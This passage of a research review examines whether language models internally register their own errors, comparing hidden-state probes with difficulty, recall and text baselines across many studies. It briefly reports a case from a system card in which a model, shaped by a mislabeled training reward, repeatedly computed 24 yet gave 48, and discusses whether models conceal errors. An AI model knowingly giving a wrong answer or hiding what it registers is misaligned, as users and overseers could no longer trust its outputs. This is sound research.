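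Some of the "errors" may be unfinished solutions. Yuan and colleagues limited reasoning to 512 tokens in at least part of their work and counted a trace as wrong if its answer did not match the correct one. A solution cut off by the limit would usually have no answer and be counted as wrong, and a probe on its last token could detect that the text had stopped mid-sentence. They do not say how often this happened. Qwen2.5-72B, whose probe had the highest score (0.98), solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 53%. The token limit could explain this gap if the larger model wrote longer solutions.

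*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a similar gap in models that answer questions about images. Two models with about 2 billion parameters identified dishes in 100 photographs and in blurred, darkened, compressed or otherwise degraded versions of them. Qwen2-VL stated an average confidence between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, and its stated confidence usually separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. The average probability of the tokens in its answers separated them better, usually with an AUROC above 0.9. SmolVLM gave a usable confidence number in only one of five pilot attempts.

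The comparison is weaker than the title suggests. Ferdous measured token probability and did not train a probe on hidden states, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiment the similar measure did no better than stated confidence. There were also very few errors. Qwen2-VL got 99 of the 100 undamaged photographs right, so its AUROC of 0.92 there depends on a single wrong answer. In the darkest photographs, where it made 78 errors, by far the most in any condition, token probability scored lower than stated confidence (0.62 against 0.68).

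### Signs of an error before the first mistake

Yuan and colleagues applied the probe at the end of the first step to test whether it only recognized bad reasoning that the model had already written. It scored 0.79 there, while a classifier trained on the words of the first step scored 0.59. They take the difference as evidence that the model has information about the coming failure that its text does not show.

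The first-step test used only 89 traces, and the 95% confidence interval for its score of 0.79 runs from 0.63 to 0.84. At the lower end, the probe would barely beat the text classifier. The paper describes the first step as capturing 98% of whole-trace performance, but the whole-trace score on these 89 traces was 0.80, well below the 0.95 on the larger set.

The text classifier was also a weak baseline. It weighted words by how often they appear in a trace and how rare they are elsewhere, then fed the weights to a logistic regression. It ignored word order and could not check arithmetic, so it could not detect a wrong calculation or a plan that made no sense. Its score of 0.59 shows that crude word statistics miss the signal, but a competent reader might still find it in the text.

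A larger study supports the finding that the signal appears early. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B work on 1,500 mathematics problems and trained probes after different numbers of tokens. After four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. It scored 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, so it did more than distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Measures based on the model's output, such as next-token uncertainty, reached at most 0.59. David, too, stopped the model at 512 tokens. More than a third of the traces reached that limit, so the probe may partly have predicted which solutions would be cut off.

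A solution usually contains no mistake after only four tokens, so results like these are evidence only of error prediction. How the signal changes over a trace is more informative. In Qwen2.5-3B, Yuan and colleagues found the largest difference between right and wrong traces at the first step, 0.41 on the probe's scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference started at 0.11 and grew to 0.38. The growth in the 7B model is what one would expect if it were responding to mistakes as it made them, although a trace that goes wrong also looks worse to an outside reader as it continues.

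### Right and wrong attempts at the same problem

Yuan and colleagues also compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces on the same problems. They had each model attempt 50 problems five times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and used the problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. They report the difference in scores as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages in standard deviations.

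| Model | d | Average score, wrong traces | Average score, right traces | Problems with both outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 18 |

The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for d, which does not match these values. For a version of Qwen 7B trained on reasoning traces from the larger model DeepSeek-R1, d was −0.30, meaning that the probe scored correct traces as slightly more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. That result was not significant (p = 0.45) and came from only 14 problems.

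A rough conversion shows how much smaller this effect is than the headline result. If the scores for right and wrong traces followed two bell curves of equal width, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A d of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, and a d of 0.13 to about 0.54. So for Qwen2.5-3B, the probe that scored 0.95 across different problems would score around 0.65 on attempts at the same one. Three of the five models do show a moderate difference, which is evidence that the probe picks up something about the particular attempt. It is a much weaker basis for saying that models are aware of their errors than 0.95 would be.

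### Labels on individual steps and answers

Because Yuan and colleagues' labels mark only final answers, studies that label each calculation or intermediate answer can test the claim more directly.

Sun and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit addition problems and kept a set in which half of its answers were wrong. They trained one probe to predict the first digit the model was about to write and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. Both were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers. The second probe must therefore have predicted the true digit in at least about 80% of the cases where the model wrote a different one.

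Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe had simply learned to add. In an early layer, probes could already recover the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, so a probe that did the addition itself should have predicted the sum well there too. It did so only in deeper layers. The researchers cautiously conclude that the model's hidden states contain partial and noisy information about the right answer that the model doesn't fully turn into output.

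An error detector can then compare the two predicted digits and flag the sum when they disagree. Most detectors of this and similar kinds were more than 90% accurate, while guessing would be 50% accurate. Probes trained only on bare sums were also about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems that used only addition, as long as the model wrote each step as an equation. Among 685 such steps, a detector correctly flagged 178 errors. When the researchers had the model redo those steps, it fixed at most 11.8%, or about 21.

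This is some of the best evidence that a model can represent the right answer internally while writing a wrong one. But the probes test error prediction, so they cannot show that the model registers a mistake after making it. Nearly all of the work is also on addition in one small model.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) comes closest to showing a model respond to a mistake it has already made. Ye, Xu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, such as how many backpacks a school has, using only correct solutions. Each step of a solution names a quantity and then computes it. The models' typical mistake is to name a quantity before working out the numbers it depends on.

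A probe that read the hidden state right after the name was 99% accurate, over all quantities, at predicting whether the quantity was ready to compute. On the model's actual mistakes, it detected that the quantity was not ready about 60% of the time. Ye and colleagues call this a "regretful" pattern. They suggest that the model has many quantities to consider before it writes the name, but afterward it focuses on computing that one, and the missing numbers become apparent. The model's accuracy improved when they used the probe to flag suspected mistakes and send the model back to the end of the previous sentence.

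The result comes from measurements in an earlier part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), which has a different emphasis. That paper traced the mistakes mainly to hidden states that wrongly marked a quantity as ready or as necessary, and the researchers could detect some mistakes before the model had written its first step. In roughly 40% of mistakes, the probe found no sign of regret that the model could have been hiding. Ye and colleagues also found that the models needed very little extra training to detect errors, but to correct them they needed many examples of mistakes followed by corrections, preferably from the start of training.

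### Reasoning models and frontier systems

Newer models often write long traces in which they reach an answer, check it and try another route. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the intermediate answers in such traces from six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split each trace at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and had another language model label each intermediate answer as right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from the hidden state at the end of each piece.

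The AUROC was above 0.7 in nearly every case, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The probabilities were usually also well calibrated, so answers scored near 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. The same method worked much less well on a Llama model not trained in long reasoning, which suggests that this training strengthens the signal. Zhang and colleagues also stopped one model's reasoning whenever the probe's score for the current answer was high enough. This reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy, and they conclude that reasoning models encode whether they are right but fail to exploit it.

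The savings came from cases in which the model kept checking an answer that was already right, so they reflect unused information about success rather than about the errors that the concealment argument concerns. Right and wrong intermediate answers also came largely from different problems, so an AUROC across all of them does not control for difficulty.

The gap between hidden states and text also appears in much larger models. *Reasoning Theater*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The researchers trained probes to predict which multiple-choice answer the model would eventually give, and asked another language model to guess it from the reasoning written so far. On easier questions, the probes could often identify the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On harder questions, the probes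 and the second model improved together. A probe that predicts the final answer does not detect whether that answer is wrong, and Goodfire says explicitly that it is not accusing the models of deception. Some doubt also appeared in the text, where changes of direction such as "Wait" were twice as common in responses for which the probe had low confidence.

Developers of closed commercial models can study the internals of their own systems. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, describes a behavior called "answer thrashing". In one training transcript, the model repeatedly calculated the area of a triangle correctly as 24 but kept writing 48. It complained about this in capital letters, wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and finally gave 48 as its answer.

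The cause appears to have been a wrong label. During training, the model had received a higher reward on this problem for answering 48. Anthropic's researchers traced the "48" to a pattern of activity associated with saying that number, which was already active while the model read the problem. Another pattern, related to admitting slips such as mistyping, was active in many transcripts of this kind. The researchers did not see such distressed behavior when they tried the model in ordinary use.

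Here a frontier model clearly registered an error and gave the wrong answer anyway. It did not hide the error, since it wrote about the mistake at length in its reasoning, but someone who saw only the final line would have missed it.

Cases where a model reaches the right answer and then abandons it are harder to interpret. *Fragile correctness cases of reasoning harming performance*, a LessWrong analysis prompted in part by a result in the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, examines reasoning models that seem to do this. It warns that on a hard question the model may just be guessing. A model that tries several answers may hit on the right one by luck, so dropping that answer doesn't show that the model had recognized it as correct.

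## The case that probes read difficulty, recall and visible text

Suppose a model attempts 200 problems, half of them hard and half easy. It gets 90% of the hard ones wrong and 10% of the easy ones. A probe that can tell hard problems from easy ones, but has no information about how any particular attempt went, would sort the answers like this:

| Problem | Suspicion | Wrong answers | Right answers |
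| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | High | 90 | 10 |
| Easy | Low | 10 | 90 |

Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. In 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them, the wrong answer is to a hard problem and the right answer is to an easy one, so the probe ranks the pair correctly. In 90 × 10 + 10 × 90 = 1,800 pairs, both problems are equally difficult, so the scores tie and each pair counts as half correct. In the other 100 pairs, the probe ranks the answers in the wrong order.

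AUROC = (8,100 + ½ × 1,800) / 10,000 = 0.90

If the model attempts each problem several times, we can compare a right and a wrong answer to the same problem. A probe that reads only the problem's difficulty gives both answers the same score, so every pair ties and the AUROC is 0.5. The same probe would score very well on the usual test, but anyone could do as well by reading the problems without the answers.

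Difficulty could therefore account for part of the 0.95 that Yuan and colleagues report. The probe may also be detecting whether the model recalled anything relevant, or features of the text that any reader could see, rather than error awareness. Researchers have tested these explanations by giving the same information to something other than the probe and measuring how much of the probe's advantage remains.

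Real question sets are usually less lopsided than the example, but difficulty still predicts correctness fairly well. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used three categories of questions, with 62%, 33% and 20% of answers correct. If the categories were equally large, predicting correctness from the category alone would give an AUROC of about 0.70. The study compared a probe on hidden states with several baselines built from the prompt, one of which included the category. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline, but scores varied by 3 to 6 points between different parts of the test. On obscure questions, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate than the baseline.

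One reason to expect this, according to the paper, is that a model's hidden states must contain its decision whether to refuse a question, since the model makes that decision itself. They need not represent whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world. Azaria and Mitchell had argued that a model does have to track truth, because truth affects what text comes next.

### Another model's hidden states as a control

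Ashuach and colleagues tested for privileged knowledge by comparing a model's own hidden states with another model's. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each probe read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer, so the experiment tested error prediction. The outside probes used the states of the other two models and of an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for comparing passages.

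On the full test sets, a model's own states did not predict its errors reliably better than other models' states did. In mathematics, the two did equally well. On the factual sets, only Gemma's own states did better, and they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors. This suggests that Gemma's states represent questions better in general, not that Gemma has special access to its own knowledge.

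The models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe on Llama's states could therefore predict Qwen's errors by detecting Llama's own. To account for this, Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, probes on a model's own states did better than probes on the other model's states in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset.

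They describe the advantage as about 5%, but this doesn't mean 5 points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own states close:

(own − outside) / (1 − outside)

In a version of the test that added Qwen3-32B, the advantage on factual questions for the three smaller models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. The largest, Gemma's on a set of trivia questions, was 6.8% by the formula, which implies scores of about 0.50 for the outside probe and 0.53 for the probe on Gemma's own hidden states. So even a probe on a model's own hidden states could barely predict that model's errors on questions where the models disagreed. Comparing the probes at the best layers gave larger advantages, up to 0.081.

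In mathematics, probes on a model's own states had no advantage over outside probes, even where the models disagreed. On one set of grade-school problems, outside probes at the best layers beat probes on the smaller models' own states by 0.09 to 0.145, though these subsets were small, with 142 to 216 problems for each pair of the smaller models. The result is more striking because the test handicaps the outside probe. If a probe on Llama's states uses Llama's difficulty with a question to predict Qwen's, that cue is misleading on every question where only one of them succeeded.

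The same handicap could account for part of the advantage on factual questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that the advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew starting around layers 10 to 15. They connect it with the model retrieving facts from memory, which also happens gradually across the layers. But the misleading cue in the outside model's states probably grows with depth too.

They also stripped questions down to their names and nouns. These fragments retained much of the predictive power for factual questions and one of the mathematics sets, so a good deal of the signal may be familiarity with the topic.

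Most of the evidence that models detect errors in their own reasoning comes from mathematics, where this control leaves no signal specific to the model. But the control only covers what a model represents after reading the question, so it would not detect a signal that arises as the model works through the problem.

### What the output already contains

Hidden states can predict errors well and still add little, if the same information is available from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured what hidden states add to almost everything else a developer could use. Their baseline had five parts: the answer itself, surface features such as its length, its text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They trained a predictor on each part, combined the predictions, and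 then added a predictor based on hidden states. The gain is

Δ = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

Both tasks were in cybersecurity. In the first, a model had to recall the catalog identifiers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer was wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The second was a multiple-choice test.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
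| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Identifiers | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

Llama usually explained its choice in the multiple-choice test. When the researchers added the full explanation to the baseline, Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually gave only a letter, so its gain hardly changed.

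The tiny gain on identifiers is weak evidence about hidden states in general, because knowing which identifiers Qwen produced was already enough for an AUROC of 0.983, which left almost no room to improve. On multiple choice, hidden states alone did better than the entire baseline for both models, even when the baseline included Llama's explanations. This is evidence that hidden states contain information that isn't obvious from the output. However, the baseline counted words and short strings of characters, much like Yuan and colleagues' text classifier, so a more capable reader of the text might have closed more of the gap.

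Probes partly read the model's confidence in its next token. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict how badly a model would predict each next token of ordinary text. In GPT-2, the correlation between the probe's score and the model's actual loss was 0.514. It dropped to 0.289 after Carmichael controlled for the probability of the model's top choice and the magnitude of the hidden state. Across 14 models, controls for confidence removed 60% of the correlation on average, with a range of 44% to 76%.

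A token's loss depends directly on the probability the model gave it, so confidence may explain less of a probe's success when the probe predicts wrong answers instead of loss. The signal left after the controls also varied a lot between models. In the Llama family, the 1-billion-parameter model kept a readable signal, while the models with 3 and 8 billion did not. Where the signal remained, it had some practical value. In question answering, a probe trained on encyclopedia text and allowed to flag 20% of the answers caught about one in eight of the confident errors that output confidence missed.

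Probes also have an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, because researchers train them on labeled examples of the task but usually question the model without giving it any. In a talk on a conference paper, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper described comparing probes with models' own answers to factual questions. The probes often did better, but there were few cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. In most disagreements, at least one of them was uncertain. Casper attributed the probes' better results mainly to better calibration. After the researchers trained a model on the same kind of examples, its answers did better than the probe.

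Casper concludes that a better score from a probe is usually not evidence of knowledge that the model doesn't express. But the result with trained models fits either account, because training may have taught the models the task or taught them to express something their hidden states already contained.

Long reasoning traces give a reader much more information than a multiple-choice answer does. Subhnil and colleagues studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems. A probe on hidden states predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven simple features of the text scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The features included how often the model checked its work or backtracked, where the final answer appeared, and how long the sentences were. The probe's lead was below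 the 0.05 that the researchers had decided in advance to require before counting a probe as using information from the hidden states. The lead was still statistically reliable, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction.

### Recalling something is not the same as being right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that, on factual questions, hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on a learned association, regardless of whether the answer is true. For example, text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago. A model that has learned this association can use it to answer many questions about his career, but it may also answer that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. When asked where an obscure person was born, the same model has no such association to draw on and may just produce a plausible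 city.

To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts built from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name, so that later computation could not draw on it, and measured how far the probabilities of the next word shifted. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

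They trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error, and found these AUROCs:

| Detector | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

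The measure in the last row, the number of people who visit the subject's Wikipedia page, requires no access to the model. For Llama's unassociated errors, it scored 0.87, only 0.06 below the probe. Much of what the probe detected there may be whether the training data contained enough about the subject.

The probe lost most of its accuracy on associated errors, which are the harder test. It still scored 0.69 for Llama, while answer probability and page views were at chance, so hidden states contain a little information about correctness that recall does not explain. The definition of associated errors makes them somewhat similar to correct answers, because it selects the errors that depend most on the subject's name. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results, but they found the same similarity when they corrupted the hidden states at the subject and at the last token,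 and the definition did not use those corruptions.

They then tried to train the models to decline questions they would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors. It refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, but also 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those questions to only 33%. If Llama had a clear internal sign of its associated errors, teaching it to decline those questions should have been easier.

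Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects. They made up 14% of answers about roughly the most popular third of subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular of the study's three groups. People probably ask more about well-known subjects, so these errors may matter more in use than you would expect from their overall number.

These findings all concern the states from which a model produces its answer, so the analysis could have missed an internal response that develops only after the answer is written.

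### Errors that a model repeats

Sampling many answers to the same question can identify the errors a model makes most consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. Using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions, they tested how well detectors could distinguish correct answers from self-consistent errors, and how well they could distinguish them from other errors. Both tests used the same number of errors, so neither had an advantage in training data.

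Probes scored 0.86 to 0.96 on the errors that varied and 0.75 to 0.86 on the self-consistent ones, a drop of 0.06 to 0.14. When the researchers trained a probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other, scores on self-consistent errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79. A detector based on disagreement among the sampled answers did worst, scoring 0.36 to 0.54. This was to be expected, because self-consistent errors show no disagreement, while some correct answers do.

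The claim that models hide their errors is most interesting for self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer and shows no outward sign of doubt. Probes are weaker on these errors but still well above chance, so they detect more than how much a model's answers vary. Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Across Qwen models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models from 1 to 70 billion, varying errors fell sharply with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

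Tan and colleagues also gave the answers to a second model and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. On science questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong consistently, the AUROCs were:

| Hidden states used | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, which wrote the answers | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B together | 0.845 |

A smaller model from a different family, given the question and Qwen's answer, detected errors almost as well as Qwen did. A much larger model did better. Combining Qwen with the smaller model helped, so their information was not identical, but another model could get most of what Qwen's states revealed about these errors by reading the question and answer. Different models often make different mistakes of this kind. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error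 only 9.6% of the time.

The choice of errors affects even the earliest results. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment and obtained nearly the same numbers. But they point out that many of the false sentences were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", because the original study had filled templates at random. A probe could reject such a sentence because it is improbable, without detecting whether it is true.

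In the repeated experiment, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.77 on 245 sentences that one of the models had written, but its accuracy was only 64% with a cutoff of 0.5. Moving the cutoff to about 0.89 raised accuracy to 73%, so the poorly placed cutoff was part of the problem. Servedio and colleagues then built harder datasets from more plausible falsehoods and from models' own answers to questions. Their results partly support the original finding, but it was still difficult to get probes to work on the models' own answers.

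### Finding the step that went wrong

A model that registers its own mistakes should show some change at the point where its reasoning fails. Subhnil and colleagues used their sampled continuations to look for that point. They also used them to distinguish what they call near misses, in which the model could still reach the right answer from every point sampled, from problems that were beyond the model and traces that a single step had ruined.

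At 8 billion parameters, the probe trained on final answers missed 81% of the single-step failures and 47% of the near misses. A miss means the probe still gave a correct answer a probability of 50% or more at the end of a wrong trace. Most traces in the data were correct, so a well-calibrated probe will often give probabilities above 50%, and a higher cutoff would catch more errors. But the cutoff doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds of failure. After controls for difficulty, trace length, where the answer appeared and the initial chance of success, the probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a single-step failure than a near miss. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the difference was 3.7 points.

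A probe that read only difficulty should catch failures on impossible problems most easily, but the probe missed them about as often as it missed single-step failures. It did best on near misses, where the outcome was still open. Together with the results on self-consistent errors, this may mean that probes respond partly to how settled the outcome is, and are weakest when a wrong outcome is firmly settled. Subhnil and colleagues did not test that explanation.

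They found that how a probe ranks the failures depends on how it is trained. The first probe scored a randomly chosen single-step failure as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. Another probe, which read the same hidden states but was trained on the success rates of sampled continuations, did so 40% of the time. So the 81% applies to one probe and is not a limit on what the hidden states contain.

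To test whether probes could locate a failing step, the researchers compared them with a rule that ignores everything except length. For a trace of L steps, the rule picks step

t = round(f × (L − 1))

where f is a fraction fitted on other traces. With 21 steps and f = 0.7, it picks step 14. This works fairly well because the failing steps come late, typically about 70% of the way through a trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps.

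For the smaller model, a probe trained on the failing steps and given the whole trace did not beat the length rule in any of ten runs on 2,289 new traces. The only probe tried on the larger model was trained on success rates, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

This result counts against a clear internal response to mistakes, but there are reasons to treat it cautiously. An average of five probes did beat the rule under one of two training schemes. The labels were noisy, since they came from 4 to 16 continuations at roughly every second step. For about half of the traces, the hidden state used for the final step came from an earlier one. There was also a faint signal at the failing step. In the larger model, the predicted chance of success was lower there than at other steps in a similar position. The researchers detected no such difference in the smaller model, where they had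 about a tenth as many traces.

### Two answers to the same question

The most direct way to answer the difficulty objection is to compare attempts at the same question, as in the worked example. Kirin did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same layers four times for each token. In each logic puzzle, the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from attempts that had not stated an answer by that point.

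On a first set of puzzles, the probe predicted the eventual result with an AUROC of 0.758. Token probabilities scored only 0.515, but the number of steps in the proof and the length of the prompt together scored 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 new puzzles, fixed the analysis in advance, and used a baseline that combined token probabilities with six facts about the puzzle. This baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may add no predictive information.

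Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle gave a clearer result. There were 73 such pairs among puzzles the probe had not seen in training:

| What read the first 48 tokens | Right answer ranked higher |
| --- | --- |
| Probe on hidden states | 74% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 75% |
| Fine-tuned language model reading the text | 72% |
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 52% |

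The confidence interval for the probe runs from 64% to 83%, well above chance, so the model's hidden states contained information that distinguished good attempts from bad ones when difficulty was held equal. But a classifier based only on which words and phrases occurred in the text distinguished them just as well.

Kirin's later checks suggest that both were picking up signs, in the opening of an attempt, of whether the model was about to answer quickly. Quick answers to these puzzles were often wrong. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the right one. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of those pairs, but in only 52% of the others. Such signs give information about the particular attempt, but they are not a judgment that the answer is wrong.

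The probe did outperform the text on the first set of puzzles in one analysis, separating right and wrong answers to the same puzzle better than the fine-tuned language model by 0.096 AUROC. There was no clear difference on the 57 pairs held out from training. In two other tests, the probe did not clearly beat chance. It ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs on grade-school mathematics, with an interval from 45% to 61%. With another version of the same model, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs on the logic puzzles, with an interval that also includes 50%.

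Difficulty also cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their probes ranked right and wrong answers to the same factual question. These rankings are weaker evidence of the model's own knowledge if another model could rank the same answers well, and experiments by Tan and colleagues suggest that another model could do quite well. Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage on factual questions, which is better evidence for information private to the model.

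A text reader can match a probe even if the probe isn't reading the text. A model's uncertainty could shape both its hidden states and its wording, and the signal would then be real but also visible in the text. Kirin's experiment cannot settle this for mistakes, because the probe read each attempt before the model had given an answer it could judge.

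## The case that models evaluate their own answers and report part of the result

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked when a model works out the confidence it states. The model could wait until it is prompted for a rating, then go back over the question and answer. Or it could evaluate the answer as soon as the answer is complete, store the result, and retrieve it when prompted for a rating.

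It is possible to tell these apart because the hidden state at a token can depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it. In the researchers' prompt, the question and the model's earlier answer come first, then a line break, and only then the instructions for rating confidence. The hidden state at that line break, or post-answer state, can therefore draw on the whole answer but on nothing about the coming request. (The prompt does open by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave before, which might itself encourage an evaluation.)

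### Where a confidence rating comes from

Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 62 layers. It answered trivia questions and chose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers took 25 correct answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers that it had rated "No chance", averaged the hidden states in each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

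v = mean(high-confidence states) − mean(low-confidence states)

Adding a multiple of v to the post-answer state for other questions raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. Since all 50 answers were correct, v marks a difference in confidence, not in correctness. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break, and in layers 30 to 35 at the last token of the prompt, where Gemma produces the rating. Changing the state had no effect at the token after the line break or at the token from which Gemma had produced the first word of its answer.

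The strongest evidence came from an experiment in which the researchers replaced Gemma's post-answer state for one question with its state for a different question. When Gemma had been confident and the replacement came from a low-confidence answer, its confidence rating fell. The reverse swap raised the rating, and replacements from answers with similar confidence had less effect. So the state holds information about confidence that carries over between unrelated questions, and is not just a record of which answer the model gave.

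They also replaced the answer with averaged values, which removed the information about what Gemma had answered, and its confidence fell sharply. Restoring the original post-answer state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none. Overwriting only the post-answer state partly disrupted Gemma's ratings. The same change had no effect in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, probably because information about confidence was also spread through the reasoning trace.

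Finally, the researchers blocked particular tokens from drawing on others. With a short prompt, cutting the rating off from the line break changed about 21% of ratings, while cutting it off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token. With the longer prompt, blocking every later token from drawing on the answer changed 70% of ratings. When only the line break could draw on the answer, 40% changed. The line break therefore passes on much, but not all, of the information the rating depends on.

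Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stored result reflects more than how probable the wording was. Six summaries of the answer's token log-probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's confidence ratings, and the post-answer state explained a further 38%. They connect this with Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which a partly separate process evaluates a choice. Despite the extra information, the ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

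### Answering, verifying and trying again

The April 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues tests whether the same state supports error detection. Gemma went through three prompts for each of 7,227 trivia questions:

1. It answered without reasoning and rated its confidence.
2. It saw the question and its answer again and had to output Y or N for whether the answer was correct.
3. It saw its verdict as well and had to give what it believed was the correct answer.

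Gemma always produced its most probable token, so its second answer could not differ from the first through random sampling. Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the second. The researchers chose trivia because it involves no reasoning to recheck, and they infer that a successful correction must draw on the model's knowledge in a different way. The second answers weaken that inference, because they were usually longer and often contained reasoning, which the first prompt had forbidden.

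At the second prompt, Gemma endorsed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Treating "yes, this is correct" as the yes response gives

d′ = z(0.98) − z(0.68) = 2.054 − 0.468 ≈ 1.59

c = −½ (2.054 + 0.468) ≈ −1.26

The study reports 1.67 and −1.34. The gap comes from a small inconsistency and from rounding, which has a large effect near 100%. The reported values correspond to rates of about 98.5% and 69.3%. According to an appendix, Gemma detected 30.8% of its errors, so it endorsed the other 69.2%.

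At those rates, Gemma rejected 540 of its 1,764 wrong answers and only about 80 of its 5,459 right ones. About 87% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were about 19% of the answers it endorsed, not far below the 24% for all answers.

Some of this leniency is reasonable. Since about three quarters of Gemma's answers were right, a verifier built to give as few wrong verdicts as possible should lean toward "yes". On the assumption of two bell curves of equal width, its best criterion is

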